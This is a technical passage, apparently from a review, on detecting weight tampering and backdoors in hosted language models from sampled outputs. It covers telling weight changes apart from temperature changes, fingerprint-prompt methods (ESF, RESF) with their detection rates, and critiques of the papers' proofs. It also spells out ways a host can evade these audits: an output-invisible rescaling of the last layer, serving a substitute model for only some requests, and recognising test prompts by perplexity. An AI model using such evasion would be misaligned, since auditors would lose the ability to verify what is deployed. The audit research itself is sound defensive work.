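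Temperature zero was easy to tell from any other setting, with a score of about 0.99. The quadratic formula does not cover this case, because $V$ falls to zero when one token has all the probability. Repeated outputs reveal the setting, since an intact 60/30/10 model at temperature 1 would output "Yes" ten times in a row only 0.6% of the time.

### Is a change of weights easier to see?

Zhang and colleagues call a temperature change "second-order" and say that replacing the model can supply "first-order" evidence. This sounds as if weight changes were inherently more visible, but the comparison is between a nudge to the temperature and the replacement of an entire model. A small change of weights is also second-order. Suppose it adds $\varepsilon u_i$ to each logit $z_i$, where $u$ gives the direction of the change and $\varepsilon$ its size. The same reasoning then gives

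$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

A temperature change is the special case in which $u$ is the logits. Hu and colleagues start from a change in the weights and reach the same conclusion, since the Fisher-information formula given earlier is quadratic in the size of that change.

What sets a weight change apart is its direction. An auditor who doesn't know the temperature has to let β absorb as much of the change as it can, and only the remainder counts as evidence of tampering. For small changes the remainder is

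$$D_{\min} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(u)\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $u$ and the logits, weighted by the recorded probabilities. If the tampering raises the unlikely tokens and lowers the likely ones in proportion to their logits, $\rho^2$ is 1 and nothing remains.

This explains why the 50/30/20 model was so hard to detect when the temperature was unknown. For that change $\rho^2$ is about 0.93, so a higher temperature accounts for 93% of the evidence. The formula predicts that the auditor needs about fifteen times as many answers as when the temperature is known, and the exact figure is about eighteen. Temperature explains almost none of the 78/5/17 change, even at the best-fitting temperature, 0.86.

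| Change from 60/30/10 | Divergence per answer | Answers needed if the temperature is known | Answers needed if any temperature is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 to 0.9 | 0.0018 | 1,600 | Not a change of weights |
| Temperature halved | 0.091 | 33 | Not a change of weights |
| Weights: 50/30/20 | 0.047 | 63 | 1,160 |
| Weights: 78/5/17 | 0.205 | 15 | 15 |
| 10% of requests go to the 78/5/17 model | 0.0016 | 1,900 | 1,900 |

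The last row is for a host that replaces the model for only some requests. Replacing it for every request takes 15 answers to detect, but replacing it for a tenth of requests is harder to detect than a temperature change of 0.1. Mixing in a fraction of another model's answers is again a second-order change if both models can give the same answers but with different probabilities.

First-order evidence comes from answers that the original model practically never gives. Suppose the substitute says "Maybe" half the time and the original never does. If a tenth of the traffic is diverted to the substitute, one answer in twenty will expose it, and the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to one over the diverted fraction. Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives this rate only when there is a separating tail, meaning responses that are common for the substitute and very rare for the original.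 Without one, the number of queries grows with the inverse square of the diverted fraction. The first-order rate therefore applies only to substitutes that are easy to recognise, not to every change of weights.

### When the two cannot be told apart

A prompt with three live tokens gives two independent log-odds. Fitting β uses one, and the other can test whether a temperature change explains the data. A prompt with two live tokens gives only one, so fitting β leaves nothing to test. For example, if the probabilities go from 80/20 to 90/10, the log-odds rise from 1.39 to 2.20, and a β of 1.58 fits exactly, even if a weight change was the cause. Temperature could be ruled out only if the two tokens swapped order.

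Several such prompts can still be useful together, because a host that uses one temperature has one β for all of them. Suppose a second prompt originally split 70/30. With a β of 1.58, it should now split about 79/21. If it now splits 65/35, its β is 0.73, and no single temperature explains both prompts. Ten two-token prompts allow nine such checks. The checks work only if the host uses the same temperature throughout, so the auditor should send all the prompts with the same settings and at about the same time.

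Some changes of weights pass every check. A model computes its logits by multiplying its last internal vector by a matrix, the final layer. If someone doubles every number in that matrix, all the logits double, which is exactly what halving the temperature does. If the host then doubles the temperature as well, the outputs are identical to the original's on every prompt. Under the definition used here this is weight tampering, since billions of stored numbers may have changed, but no test based on outputs can find it. (In models that reuse the same matrix to read their input, doubling it would alter the input too, and the equivalence would fail.)

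Zhang and colleagues conclude that another model could imitate the original through temperature alone only if its logits equaled the original's multiplied by the same constant in every context. Strictly, the logits in each context may also all be shifted by a constant specific to that context, since softmax cancels it. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) describes temperature as the simplest of a class of adjustments that multiply the list of logits by a matrix and add a constant to each one. For Llama 3's vocabulary, that matrix has more than 16 billion entries, and a temperature change sets all of them with one number. An ordinary fine-tuning run is very unlikely to match the effect of a temperature change by accident on many prompts.

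A change that no temperature explains need not come from the weights, as Anthropic's sampler fault showed. A new system prompt or a penalty on repeated words can also cause one, and so can a change in reasoning effort. When Zhang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, for random digits, 41% of its answers began with 274 at minimal effort and 8% at high effort, with the same weights. An auditor who finds such a change can rule out temperature alone as the cause, but still has to exclude the other innocent explanations.

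### Preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to change a model's weights, trains the model to give answers that people prefer and usually makes it more confident. If the extra confidence were uniform, an auditor could not distinguish further RLHF by the host from a lower temperature.

The best-known evidence that RLHF can resemble a temperature change is a quick experiment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). It tested calibration, meaning whether answers to which a model gives 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless appeared badly overconfident, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. The paper adds that earlier RLHF models had scored much like an ordinary language model at a lower temperature on a test of gender bias. Taken literally,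 the calibration result would mean that RLHF had multiplied the log-odds by about 2.5, which would turn probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% into 84%, 15% and 1%.

The experiment does not support such a literal reading. A calibration curve pools the answers to many questions and compares confidence with correctness, so it can look right on average even if the model's confidence on individual questions has moved in different directions. It also does not compare the trained model's probabilities with the original's, token by token. The same paper warns that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature cannot correct.

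The training objective shows what an exact match would require. As *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) sets it out, RLHF maximises the average reward $r(y)$ of an answer $y$, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty and $\pi_0(y)$ the starting model's probability for the answer, the best possible result is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\lambda\big)$$

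For this to be a power of $\pi_0$, the reward has to be a constant plus a multiple of $\ln \pi_0(y)$, which means people would have to prefer answers exactly to the extent that the model was already likely to give them. Real preferences also depend on content. A reward that discouraged "Sure" and favoured "No" would push the model toward something like 78/5/17. Even a reward of exactly the required form would raise the probabilities of whole answers to a power, which differs from the effect of temperature when answers have more than one token, as the example with "Sure." showed.

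Later work on calibration is consistent with the idea that preference training partly resembles a change of temperature. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* notes that RLHF often significantly degrades token-level calibration. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) says that preference-based methods can substantially alter output distributions. It lists a single fitted temperature among the widely used remedies, but proposes adjusting calibration and the model together instead of applying one fixed correction afterwards. An auditor could easily mistake preference training for a temperature change on one prompt with two likely answers, but preference training is much less likely to look like a temperature change with the same β on twenty prompts.

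### Working out the settings from the answers

An auditor who knows the model can estimate the host's settings from sampled outputs. In 2023, two groups showed how to do this, aiming to copy or expose a service's settings. Both assumed the model was known.

The method of Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, starts by repeating a request to see whether the answers vary. If they do, it compares the known probabilities $p$ of two tokens with their observed frequencies $p'$:

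$$T = \frac{\ln(p_i/p_j)}{\ln(p'_i/p'_j)}$$

This is the log-odds rule solved for temperature. It still works after top-k or nucleus truncation if the host applies temperature first. In the running example, a top-p of 0.95 removes "No", so the auditor sees 80% "Yes" and 20% "Sure". Dividing the log-odds of "Yes" against "Sure" at temperature 1, ln 2, by the observed log-odds, ln 4, still gives the correct temperature, 0.5.

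The auditor next works out how the host truncates the distribution. If the number of distinct tokens is the same for every prompt, the host is probably using top-k, and that number is k. Otherwise the auditor applies the estimated temperature to the known probabilities and divides the result by the observed frequency. For "Yes" this gives 0.783/0.80, or 0.978. Naseh and colleagues take this as the estimate of top-p, whose true value here is 0.95, but it is actually the total probability of the tokens that survived truncation. Any top-p above 0.783 and up to 0.978 would have kept the same two tokens, so one prompt can only narrow the setting to that range. Using the estimate in place of the true value reproduces the same distribution on that prompt, as they point out, but it may not do so on another.

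In the example, truncation pushed the ratio below 1. Without it, "Yes" would have appeared 78.3% of the time and the ratio would have been exactly 1. Their description therefore has the logic backwards where they write that a ratio different from 1 indicates that the host uses neither top-k nor nucleus sampling.

They report nearly perfect identification of the decoding method, at a cost of $0.80 to $40 for four versions of GPT-3. They tested decoders they had set up themselves, not deployed services. They also tried a defence that a host could use, which shifted the estimates of temperature and top-p by 0.1 on average without much effect on text quality.

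Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, ask for something with many nearly equally likely answers, such as a random adverb, and count the different words returned. To tell top-k from top-p, they use two prompts with very different numbers of possible answers, such as 504 adverbs and 13 months (the list included Ramadan). Top-k allows the same number of words for both, while top-p allows many more adverbs than months.

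On 100 test systems built on GPT-2 XL, with k between 1 and 500, the estimate of k was exact 44% of the time and within 5 of the true value 80% of the time. The results table also gives an average error of 0.9, which cannot be right if it means the average distance from the true k. The 20% of estimates that were off by more than 5 would alone bring that average above 1.

To estimate top-p, the method counts the distinct tokens it has seen and adds up the known probabilities of that many tokens. Temperature disrupts this estimate, as Ippolito and colleagues acknowledge. In the running example, only two tokens appear at temperature 0.5 and a top-p of 0.95. An auditor who assumes temperature 1 would add 60% and 30% and conclude that top-p is 0.90. The token count cannot distinguish a lower temperature from a lower top-p, but the token frequencies can, because the two tokens split 80/20 at temperature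 0.5 and 67/33 at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.90.

The same difficulty affects their estimate for ChatGPT. Asked to roll a twenty-sided die, it returned only 14 of the 20 numbers. Estimates of top-p from four prompts ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 and averaged 0.81. They did not have ChatGPT's own probabilities, so they used those of the closest match to its answers among five GPT-3 versions. If ChatGPT's training had made it more confident than GPT-3, some numbers would have become rare without any truncation, and the method would have counted that as a low top-p. They also note that a service that sends requests at random to several models, each of which always gives its top answer, would look like one model with top-k sampling.

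*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) estimates temperature from ordinary text instead of repeated short answers. The method runs the text through a model whose logits are available and finds the temperature at which the total logit of the text's tokens equals its expected value under the model, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Applied to the 50/30/20 answers, it gives 1.9, the temperature that makes the tampering hardest to detect.

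With $n$ answers, the standard error of the β estimate is about $1/\sqrt{nV}$, where $V$ is the same as before, so a hundred answers from the 60/30/10 model fix β only to within about 0.18. At very low temperatures the estimate breaks down. At 0.1, "Yes" has a 99.9% probability, so a hundred answers will all be "Yes" about nine times out of ten, and every lower temperature fits that result at least as well. Mikhaylovskiy found this in practice, using texts of 200 tokens at temperatures from nearly zero to 2.4. For most models, the estimates were close to the true value in the middle of the range. They went wrong at the low end, where different temperatures produced the same text, and also at the high end, which the paper does not explain.

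Mikhaylovskiy then estimated the temperature of one model's text using another model's logits, as an auditor unknowingly does when a host has replaced the model. If the two sets of logits differed only by a constant factor, the estimates would be off by that factor at every temperature. For some pairs, mostly similar models from the same family, the estimates were close to the true temperature. For others they were consistently too high, which Mikhaylovskiy attributes to the narrower distributions of fine-tuned models, especially reasoning models. For still others they followed an S-shaped curve or had almost no relation to the true temperature. The accuracy of a temperature estimate therefore depends on using the right weights, so an auditor checking the weights has to estimate the temperature from the same answers.

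## Choosing prompts with access to the weights

An owner with the weights can calculate in advance how much the answer to a given prompt would change if someone tampered with them. This is worth doing because unoptimised prompts performed poorly in the earlier trial on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which suggests that the answers to most prompts would change very little.

### Why ordinary prompts respond weakly

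A change of weights alters the answer to a prompt only if it alters the gaps between the logits of tokens the model might actually draw, because softmax cancels any rise that all the logits share. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) measure this effect with Fisher information in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*. Each token's logit changes at some rate as a given weight changes. The Fisher information for that weight, at one position in the text, is the variance of these rates across tokens, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. In their example, "She drank a cup of", a weight that favours drinks in general raises the logits of "tea" and "coffee" together and hardly affects the choice between them.

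They measured the effect on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open-weight model, as it answered mathematics problems. The variance under the model's own probabilities was 16% of what it would be if every token in the vocabulary counted equally. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it fell to 4%. Likely tokens evidently depend on the weights in similar ways, so a small change to the weights mostly moves them together.

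Tampering shifts the probabilities even less when the model is confident in its answer. Suppose it changes the logit gap between two candidate tokens by 0.2. A 50/50 split becomes 55/45, and an auditor needs about 600 answers before the evidence favours a change by twenty to one. With a 99/1 split, the less likely token's probability only moves to about 1.2% or 0.8%, depending on the direction of the change, and the auditor needs roughly 15,000 answers. Many everyday questions have one obvious first word, so they are close to the 99/1 case.

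### From KL divergence to the Fisher trace

The link between a prompt's Fisher information and the number of answers needed comes from a short expansion, which Hu and colleagues set out in an appendix. Let $p_0(y)$ be the intact model's probability for first token $y$, and $p_\Delta(y)$ its probability after a small change $\Delta$ to the weights. Then

$$\ln p_\Delta(y) \approx \ln p_0(y) + \Delta^\top g_y + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top K_y\Delta$$

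where $g_y$ holds the first derivatives of $\ln p_0(y)$ with respect to the weights and $K_y$ the second derivatives. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln p_0(y) - \ln p_\Delta(y)$ over the intact model's answers. The constant terms cancel. The linear term averages to zero, because probabilities always add up to 1 and their total therefore has no slope. The average of $K_y$ is $-F$, where $F = \sum_y p_0(y)\,g_y g_y^\top$ is the Fisher information matrix, and this leaves

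$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$$

The owner does not know $\Delta$ in advance. Suppose, though, that it has length $\eta$ and is equally likely to point in any direction among the model's $d$ weights. The average of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ is then $\eta^2/d$ times the identity matrix, so the average divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] \approx \frac{\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)}{2d}$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(F)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries of $F$, which is the prompt's Fisher information added up over all the weights. Since $\eta$ and $d$ are the same for every prompt, the prompt with the largest trace gives the largest average divergence. Designers therefore look for prompts with a large trace.

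A large trace does not make a prompt sensitive to everything. A prompt with three live tokens has two independent log-odds, so to a first approximation it responds to only two combinations of Qwen2.5-0.5B's half a billion weights. Tampering that leaves both combinations alone is invisible to that prompt. (Hu and colleagues treat maximising the trace as equivalent to maximising the largest eigenvalue of $F$, which describes the single most visible direction. The two coincide for a prompt with two live tokens but can differ when there are more.)

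Real tampering does not change weights at random either, so the Fisher information that matters is the information along the direction of the actual change, as *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) notes. In its experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information included 47% of the 1% with the largest training gradients. Training only the top 0.1% achieved 85% of the improvement from training all the weights. Training thus acts mostly on weights that matter for the text the model was already producing, while a strange-looking fingerprint prompt may be sensitive to different weights. Random directions probably describe the rounding errors from quantization better than they describe a backdoor.

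### ESF: the length of a hidden vector

Bai and colleagues start from the same measure that He and colleagues used for pictures, the combined size of the derivatives of all the model's outputs with respect to all its weights. Searching for a prompt that maximises this measure takes a lot of computation, because working out how these derivatives change with the prompt requires second derivatives.

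Their method, ESF, avoids these by using only the last layer's gradient. That layer computes the logits as $z = W_L h + b$, where $h$ is the penultimate layer's output vector. The derivative of each logit with respect to its own row of $W_L$ is $h$, so for a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the size of the last layer's gradient is $\sqrt{|V|}\,\lVert h\rVert$. Since $|V|$ is fixed, the owner only has to find prompts that make $\lVert h\rVert$ large, which requires only first derivatives.

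On two Nvidia H20 chips, this shortcut cut the time to make one prompt for Llama 3 8B from 1,017 seconds to 299, and the memory from 105 gigabytes to 66. Across five models, it saved an average of about 71% of the time and 37% of the memory. It made detection somewhat worse when the auditor used a single prompt. Against backdoors trained into the last three layers, prompts made with the full gradient detected 62.2% of tampered copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, while ESF prompts detected 47.6%. On the other four models, the detection rate fell by between 2 and 9 points. With five prompts, both methods detected at least 99.6%.

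The theory behind the shortcut is weaker than these results. Bai and colleagues justify using one layer in place of all by assuming that the slope of every activation function (the nonlinear step in a layer) stays between two positive limits. They also assume that no weight matrix shrinks any vector to almost nothing, and that normalisation layers change a vector's length by a factor within fixed limits. They concede that the activation function in current models can have a negative slope, but argue that this rarely matters. The other two assumptions are more clearly false. Every feed-forward block in a transformer contains a matrix whose output has fewer entries than its input, and such a matrix must send some nonzero vectors to zero. A normalisation layer gives almost exactly the same output when its input doubles, so the factor does not stay within fixed limits as the input grows.

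Even if the assumptions held, the proof would show only that one layer's sensitivity lies between two fixed multiples of another's, so raising one need not raise the other. If the multiples were 1 and 4, one layer's sensitivity could double from 1 to 2 while the other's fell from 4 to 2. Better evidence that they rise together comes from an experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, in which Bai and colleagues maximised the last layer's gradient and the gradients of the other layers rose with it.

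They also claim that a prompt's expected shift in output is at least a fixed multiple of its gradient size. The proof treats the gradient size as the least that a change of given length can move the logits, when it is really an upper limit. Averaged over random directions, the logits do move in proportion to the gradient, by the same reasoning that led to the Fisher trace. But moving the logits does not always move the probabilities. At temperature 1, the last layer's share of the Fisher trace is

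$$\mathrm{tr}(F_L) = \lVert h\rVert^2\Big(1-\sum_i p_i^2\Big)$$

The factor in brackets is the chance that two draws from the model differ. It is 54% for the 60/30/10 example and 2% for a 99/1 split. ESF maximises the length of $h$ without this factor, so it can favour prompts whose logits move a lot while the answer stays the same. This is less harmful in ESF than it would be elsewhere, because ESF tests for tokens outside a recorded set of 50, and a large enough change in the logits can produce one.

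### Choosing prompts that complement each other

A second sensitive prompt adds little if it responds to the same changes as the first. When tampering adds $\Delta W$ to the final matrix, the logits move by $\Delta W\,h$, so the tampering has the same effect on prompts whose vectors $h$ point the same way. ESF therefore picks the first prompt at random, then repeatedly adds the candidate whose $h$ is farthest from the nearest $h$ already chosen.

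With two prompts, this selection raised detection of the last-three-layer backdoor on Qwen2.5-0.5B from 61.6% for randomly chosen pairs to 88.2%. A single prompt detected 47.6%, so two independent prompts would have detected $1-0.524^2$, or about 72.5%. Random pairs fell below that figure because both prompts tended to miss the same tampered models, while spread-out pairs exceeded it because one prompt often detected what the other missed. Some of the gain may also come from favouring prompts that are individually more sensitive, since the distance between two vectors grows with their length.

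The accompanying proof does not explain the gain. It starts from a standard bound showing that unusually long vectors are rare, but its conclusion, that a batch of prompts almost certainly contains one, is the opposite of what the bound implies.

### RESF: a steep slope and a confident answer

Hu and colleagues take a different route to the Fisher trace. Computing the trace exactly requires a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. They use the entropy of the first token instead,

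$$H(x) = -\sum_y p_0(y)\ln p_0(y)$$

which is a single number and needs only one gradient. Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same token and 0.90 for the 60/30/10 example. RESF searches for the prompt $x$ that maximises

$$J(x) = S(x) - \lambda H(x), \qquad S(x) = \lVert\nabla_\theta H(x)\rVert$$

$S$ measures how steeply the entropy changes with the weights $\theta$. The second term, which has a positive coefficient $\lambda$, favours prompts that the intact model answers almost the same way every time. Hu and colleagues want such prompts in order to avoid false alarms.

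The two terms conflict because confident answers normally respond weakly to changes in the weights. With two plausible tokens, the logit gap must be about five times as responsive at a 99/1 split as at an 80/20 split to reach the same $S$. A prompt that scores well on both terms must therefore have logits that are very sensitive to the weights. Tampering may then raise the 1% token's probability so much that it becomes the usual answer, which a handful of queries would reveal.

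The search starts from 20 random tokens, each of which the model reads as a vector of numbers. First, 500 steps of gradient ascent adjust these vectors freely. The result, called a soft prompt, can't be typed because its vectors no longer correspond to tokens. Then 200 steps of a procedure called Greedy Coordinate Gradient replace the vectors with nearby real tokens, with the aim of keeping the sensitivity. An auditor sends text rather than tokens, so the owner should also check that the text of the finished prompt splits back into the same tokens.

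An ablation, in which Hu and colleagues removed each term in turn, shows that both contribute. These are the detection rates for poisoned copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B with one prompt:

| What the attacker trained | Both terms | $S$ alone | Low entropy alone | Unoptimised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 89.4% | 64.3% | 42.9% | 23.7% |
| Last three layers | 62.1% | 50.1% | 35.2% | 15.3% |
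| LoRA | 42.3% | 28.6% | 16.1% | 14.2% |

Prompts optimised only for low entropy clearly outperformed unoptimised prompts in two of the three cases, even though that search did not optimise for sensitivity. This is probably because any other token is strong evidence of tampering when the intact model nearly always gives one token, and RESF's test also reacts to tokens outside its recorded list. However, the ablation doesn't include false-alarm rates for the separate terms, so part of the difference between the columns could arise because some prompts make the test more likely to flag any model, tampered or not.

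Low entropy also lets the owner optimise the prompt for more than one token. Because the first token is nearly certain, the owner can append it to the prompt and optimise the second in the same way, then the third. Checking three tokens instead of one raised detection of the LoRA backdoor from 42% to 69%, but each extra token requires another full search.

### What the entropy gradient leaves out

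$S$ has a drawback for an auditor who has to allow for temperature. Suppose tampering adds $\varepsilon u_i$ to each logit $z_i$, as in the earlier comparison of weight and temperature changes. At temperature 1, the entropy then changes by approximately

$$\delta H \approx -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}(u, z)$$

Only the part of the change that is correlated with the logits affects the entropy, and this is exactly the part that a different temperature could explain. Fitting the sharpening exponent β removes it from the evidence. Averaged over random directions, the divergence that remains is

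$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\min}] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2d}\left(\mathrm{tr}(F) - \frac{S^2}{V}\right)$$

where $V$ is the variance of the logits. Of two prompts with the same trace and the same $V$, the one with the larger $S$ is thus the worse choice when the temperature is unknown.

If tampering swaps the probabilities of "Sure" and "No" in the running example, giving 60/10/30, the entropy stays at 0.90. A change of temperature could not have caused this swap, and at a known temperature about 14 answers would be enough to detect it. $S$ is also zero when the live tokens are exactly tied, because entropy is at its maximum there, even though tied prompts can be very sensitive to small changes.

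A high $S$ can still be useful. Prompts with very reactive logits probably have both a large trace and a large $S$, so a search for either is likely to find both. The check for unrecorded tokens also does not depend on the fitted temperature. But an owner with enough compute would do better to maximise the quantity in brackets directly.

### Checking the propositions

Hu and colleagues support their objective with two propositions and a lemma about statistical power, none of which holds as stated. Proposition 5.1 bounds the chance of drawing a token other than the intact model's top token by $H/\ln|V|$. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, $\ln|V|$ is 11.76. A 50/50 split between two tokens has an entropy $H$ of 0.693, so the bound is 0.06, but the true chance is 0.5.

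The proof chooses the wrong worst case by assuming that the remaining probability is spread evenly over all the other tokens. For a given entropy, an even spread gives the smallest chance of missing the top token, so it is actually the best case. The reasoning resembles Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the error in terms of entropy. Upper bounds came from separate work, possibly first in 1965, according to *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012).

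Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, list two valid upper bounds on the probability that a sampled token is not the top one. They are $1-e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy in nats, and half the entropy in bits. The first holds because entropy is the average of $-\ln p_i$, and an average is at least as large as its smallest value, which here belongs to the top token. The top token's probability is therefore at least $e^{-H}$.

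| Probabilities | True chance of missing the top token | Proposition 5.1 | $1-e^{-H}$ | Half of $H$ in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 5.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 60/30/10 | 40% | 7.6% | 59% | 65% |
| 99/1 | 1% | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

According to Proposition 5.2, any sufficiently small change of length $\eta$ lowers the top token's probability by at least an amount proportional to $\eta$. This cannot be true of every change, since reversing one that lowers the probability gives one that raises it. The proof wrongly uses the largest possible drop in probability as a lower bound on the drop. The result holds only for changes in the direction that lowers the probability fastest, which a host trying to escape detection would have good reason to avoid. For a random change of the same length to half a billion weights, the typical effect is smaller by a factor of about 22,000, the square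 root of the number of weights, and the probability rises half the time.

A large $S$ does not guarantee a steep slope in the top token's probability, though the proposition also assumes that it does. If a weight moves probability only between "Sure" and "No", the entropy changes but the probability of "Yes" stays at 60%. Hu and colleagues do show, in Lemma 4.1, that the Fisher trace is at least $S^2/(\ln|V|)^2$. One step of that proof fails for very unlikely tokens, but the conclusion holds for large vocabularies. They call the bound tight, but in the 60/30/10 example, $V$, which is 0.315, could replace the divisor of 138.

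Their remaining claim, that the power of the best test based on a single answer always rises with the KL divergence, is false. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a change from 50/50 to 60/40 has a divergence of 0.020, and the best test detects it 6% of the time. A change from 95/5 to 93/7 has a divergence of only 0.003, but the best test detects it 7% of the time, because the auditor can raise the alarm whenever the rarer token appears.

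The claim holds when the auditor collects many answers. By Stein's lemma, the best test's chance of missing a change at a fixed false-alarm rate shrinks roughly as $e^{-nD}$, where $n$ is the number of answers and $D$ is the divergence of the intact distribution from the altered one. With 100 answers, the order of the two examples reverses, and the best test detects the change to 60/40 about 64% of the time and the change to 93/7 about 23% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues prove that for small changes, in the limit of many answers, the best test's power depends only on $n$ times the prompt's Fisher information along the direction of the change.

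There is therefore some justification for using $S-\lambda H$ to search for prompts. An entropy below 0.01 guarantees that the intact model gives its top answer at least 99% of the time, and a high $S$ implies a lower bound on the Fisher trace. Neither fact guarantees that a prompt will reveal a particular change, so the owner should choose among the candidates by testing them on deliberately fine-tuned or quantized copies of the model.

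### What the prompts cost, and how odd they look

RESF takes about 8 hours to make 100 prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model on two H20 chips, or nearly 5 minutes per prompt. The owner has to make the prompts one at a time because RESF uses second derivatives and standard software averages gradients over a batch. ESF takes about two and a half minutes per candidate on Qwen2.5-7B, but Bai and colleagues made 2,500 candidates and kept only 500. Making all 2,500 one after another would take about 102 hours, or 12 minutes for each prompt kept.

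The owner may also need to replace prompts, because a host that learns them can alter the model while preserving its answers to them. Bai and colleagues simulated this attack by fine-tuning the model to preserve its answers to half of their prompts, which they treated as leaked. Detection with a single leaked prompt fell to zero, while unleaked prompts lost only a little power.

If the prompts are easy to recognise, a host can evade detection without a leak by keeping an intact copy of the model to answer anything that looks like a test. It could recognise them by their perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. A perplexity of 22 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 22 equally likely tokens. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, RESF's 20-token prompts had an average perplexity of 5,729, against 22 for ordinary instructions of the same length. ESF's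 unconstrained prompts averaged more than 5.5 million.

To disguise their prompts, Hu and colleagues split the 20 tokens into four groups of five and placed them at equal intervals in 100 tokens of ordinary text, optimising the groups together. This lowered the average perplexity to 32, but much of the improvement comes from averaging in the ordinary text. If that text keeps a perplexity of about 22, the 20 inserted tokens must still have a perplexity of about 230. A host that scored the text five tokens at a time could probably still find them. Hu and colleagues say the disguised prompts remain robust but give no detection rates for them.

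Disguising prompts as ordinary text can make them less sensitive to tampering. Bai and colleagues added a term to the search that keeps each prompt close in meaning to an ordinary piece of text, which reduced the perplexity to 66. They detected 27.6% of tampered models with one such prompt and 93.4% with five. In their main trial of fine-tuning, backdoors and quantization, the lowest rates for unconstrained prompts were 43.4% with one prompt and 99.2% with five. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict in image classifiers, where more sensitive test pictures are inherently easier to tell from ordinary ones and disguising them makes them less sensitive.

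## Testing the answers when the temperature is unknown

An auditor sends the prompts to the host, gets back a few tokens, and has to decide whether the original weights could have produced them. The host may not have disclosed its temperature, or may have named one that nobody can confirm. ESF checks each answer against a list that is the same at every temperature, so the auditor doesn't need to know the temperature. RESF estimates the temperature from how often answers repeat.

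### A list of fifty tokens

For each prompt, Bai and colleagues record the 50 tokens that the intact model ranks most likely to begin the answer. The auditor then sends each prompt once, and the test reports tampering if the first token of any answer is not on that prompt's list.

Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so it never changes this list. A host that samples with a top-k of 50 or less cannot cause a false alarm with the intact weights at any temperature, unless a rounding difference swaps the 50th and 51st tokens. The risk comes from a host that lets the model choose among more than 50 tokens. Bai and colleagues tried four samplers on backdoored copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each cell gives the rate with one prompt and then with five:

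| Host's sampler | All weights trained | LoRA | Last three layers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top-p 0.70, top-k 10 | 99.4% / 100% | 98.8% / 100% | 98.2% / 100% | 0 / 0 |
| top-p 0.80, top-k 20 | 95.2% / 100% | 92.4% / 100% | 90.0% / 100% | 0 / 0 |
| top-p 0.92, top-k 50 | 91.4% / 100% | 70.4% / 99.8% | 59.8% / 98.4% | 0 / 0 |
| top-p 0.95, top-k 100 | 80.2% / 100% | 62.2% / 99.0% | 47.8% / 96.8% | 11.2% / 2.8% |

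In the loosest setting, tokens ranked 51st to 100th made up 11.2% of the intact model's answers. Tokens ranked that low would be very rare on an everyday prompt, so ESF's prompts evidently spread the model's probability over many tokens. This is unsurprising because the search for prompts ignores entropy. A host with no top-k limit would probably cause more false alarms, and a higher temperature on such a host would add to them. Bai and colleagues varied top-p and top-k but not temperature.

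Detection also fell as the sampler became looser, and the paper does not explain why. A tight sampler returns only the altered model's most likely tokens. Perhaps these had changed more than the less likely tokens, many of which were still on the old list.

Checking more of the answer helps somewhat. For the backdoor in the last three layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, checking three tokens instead of one raised the single-prompt detection rate from 47.6% to 62.4%. The third token alone is slightly less useful than the first, because its list has to cover whatever the first two tokens might have been.

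RESF is designed to catch what such a list cannot, which is tampering that only changes the probabilities of the listed tokens.

### Unrecorded tokens that appear too early

Hu and colleagues send each prompt up to 100 times and compare the answers with probabilities recorded at temperature 0.7. They record only tokens above 1%, and write $p_{\text{out}}$ for the probability that all other tokens have between them. An intact model will return one of these unrecorded tokens sooner or later. Rule E, the first of RESF's two rules, therefore reports tampering only if one appears within the first $N_E$ draws:

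$$N_E = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-\alpha_E)}{\ln(1-p_{\text{out}})} \right\rceil$$

Here $\alpha_E$ is the false-alarm rate the auditor accepts from this rule, which Hu and colleagues set at 1%. The chance that an intact model produces no unrecorded token in $N$ draws is $(1-p_{\text{out}})^N$, and the formula gives the $N$ at which this chance has fallen to 99%. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is 0.001, the result is 0.01005/0.0010005, or 10.05, which rounds up to 11.

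Rounding up slightly exceeds the budget, because an intact model returns an unrecorded token within 11 draws 1.09% of the time. The excess becomes serious when unrecorded tokens are more probable. The last column below shows the case where tampering has raised unrecorded tokens to 20% of all answers.

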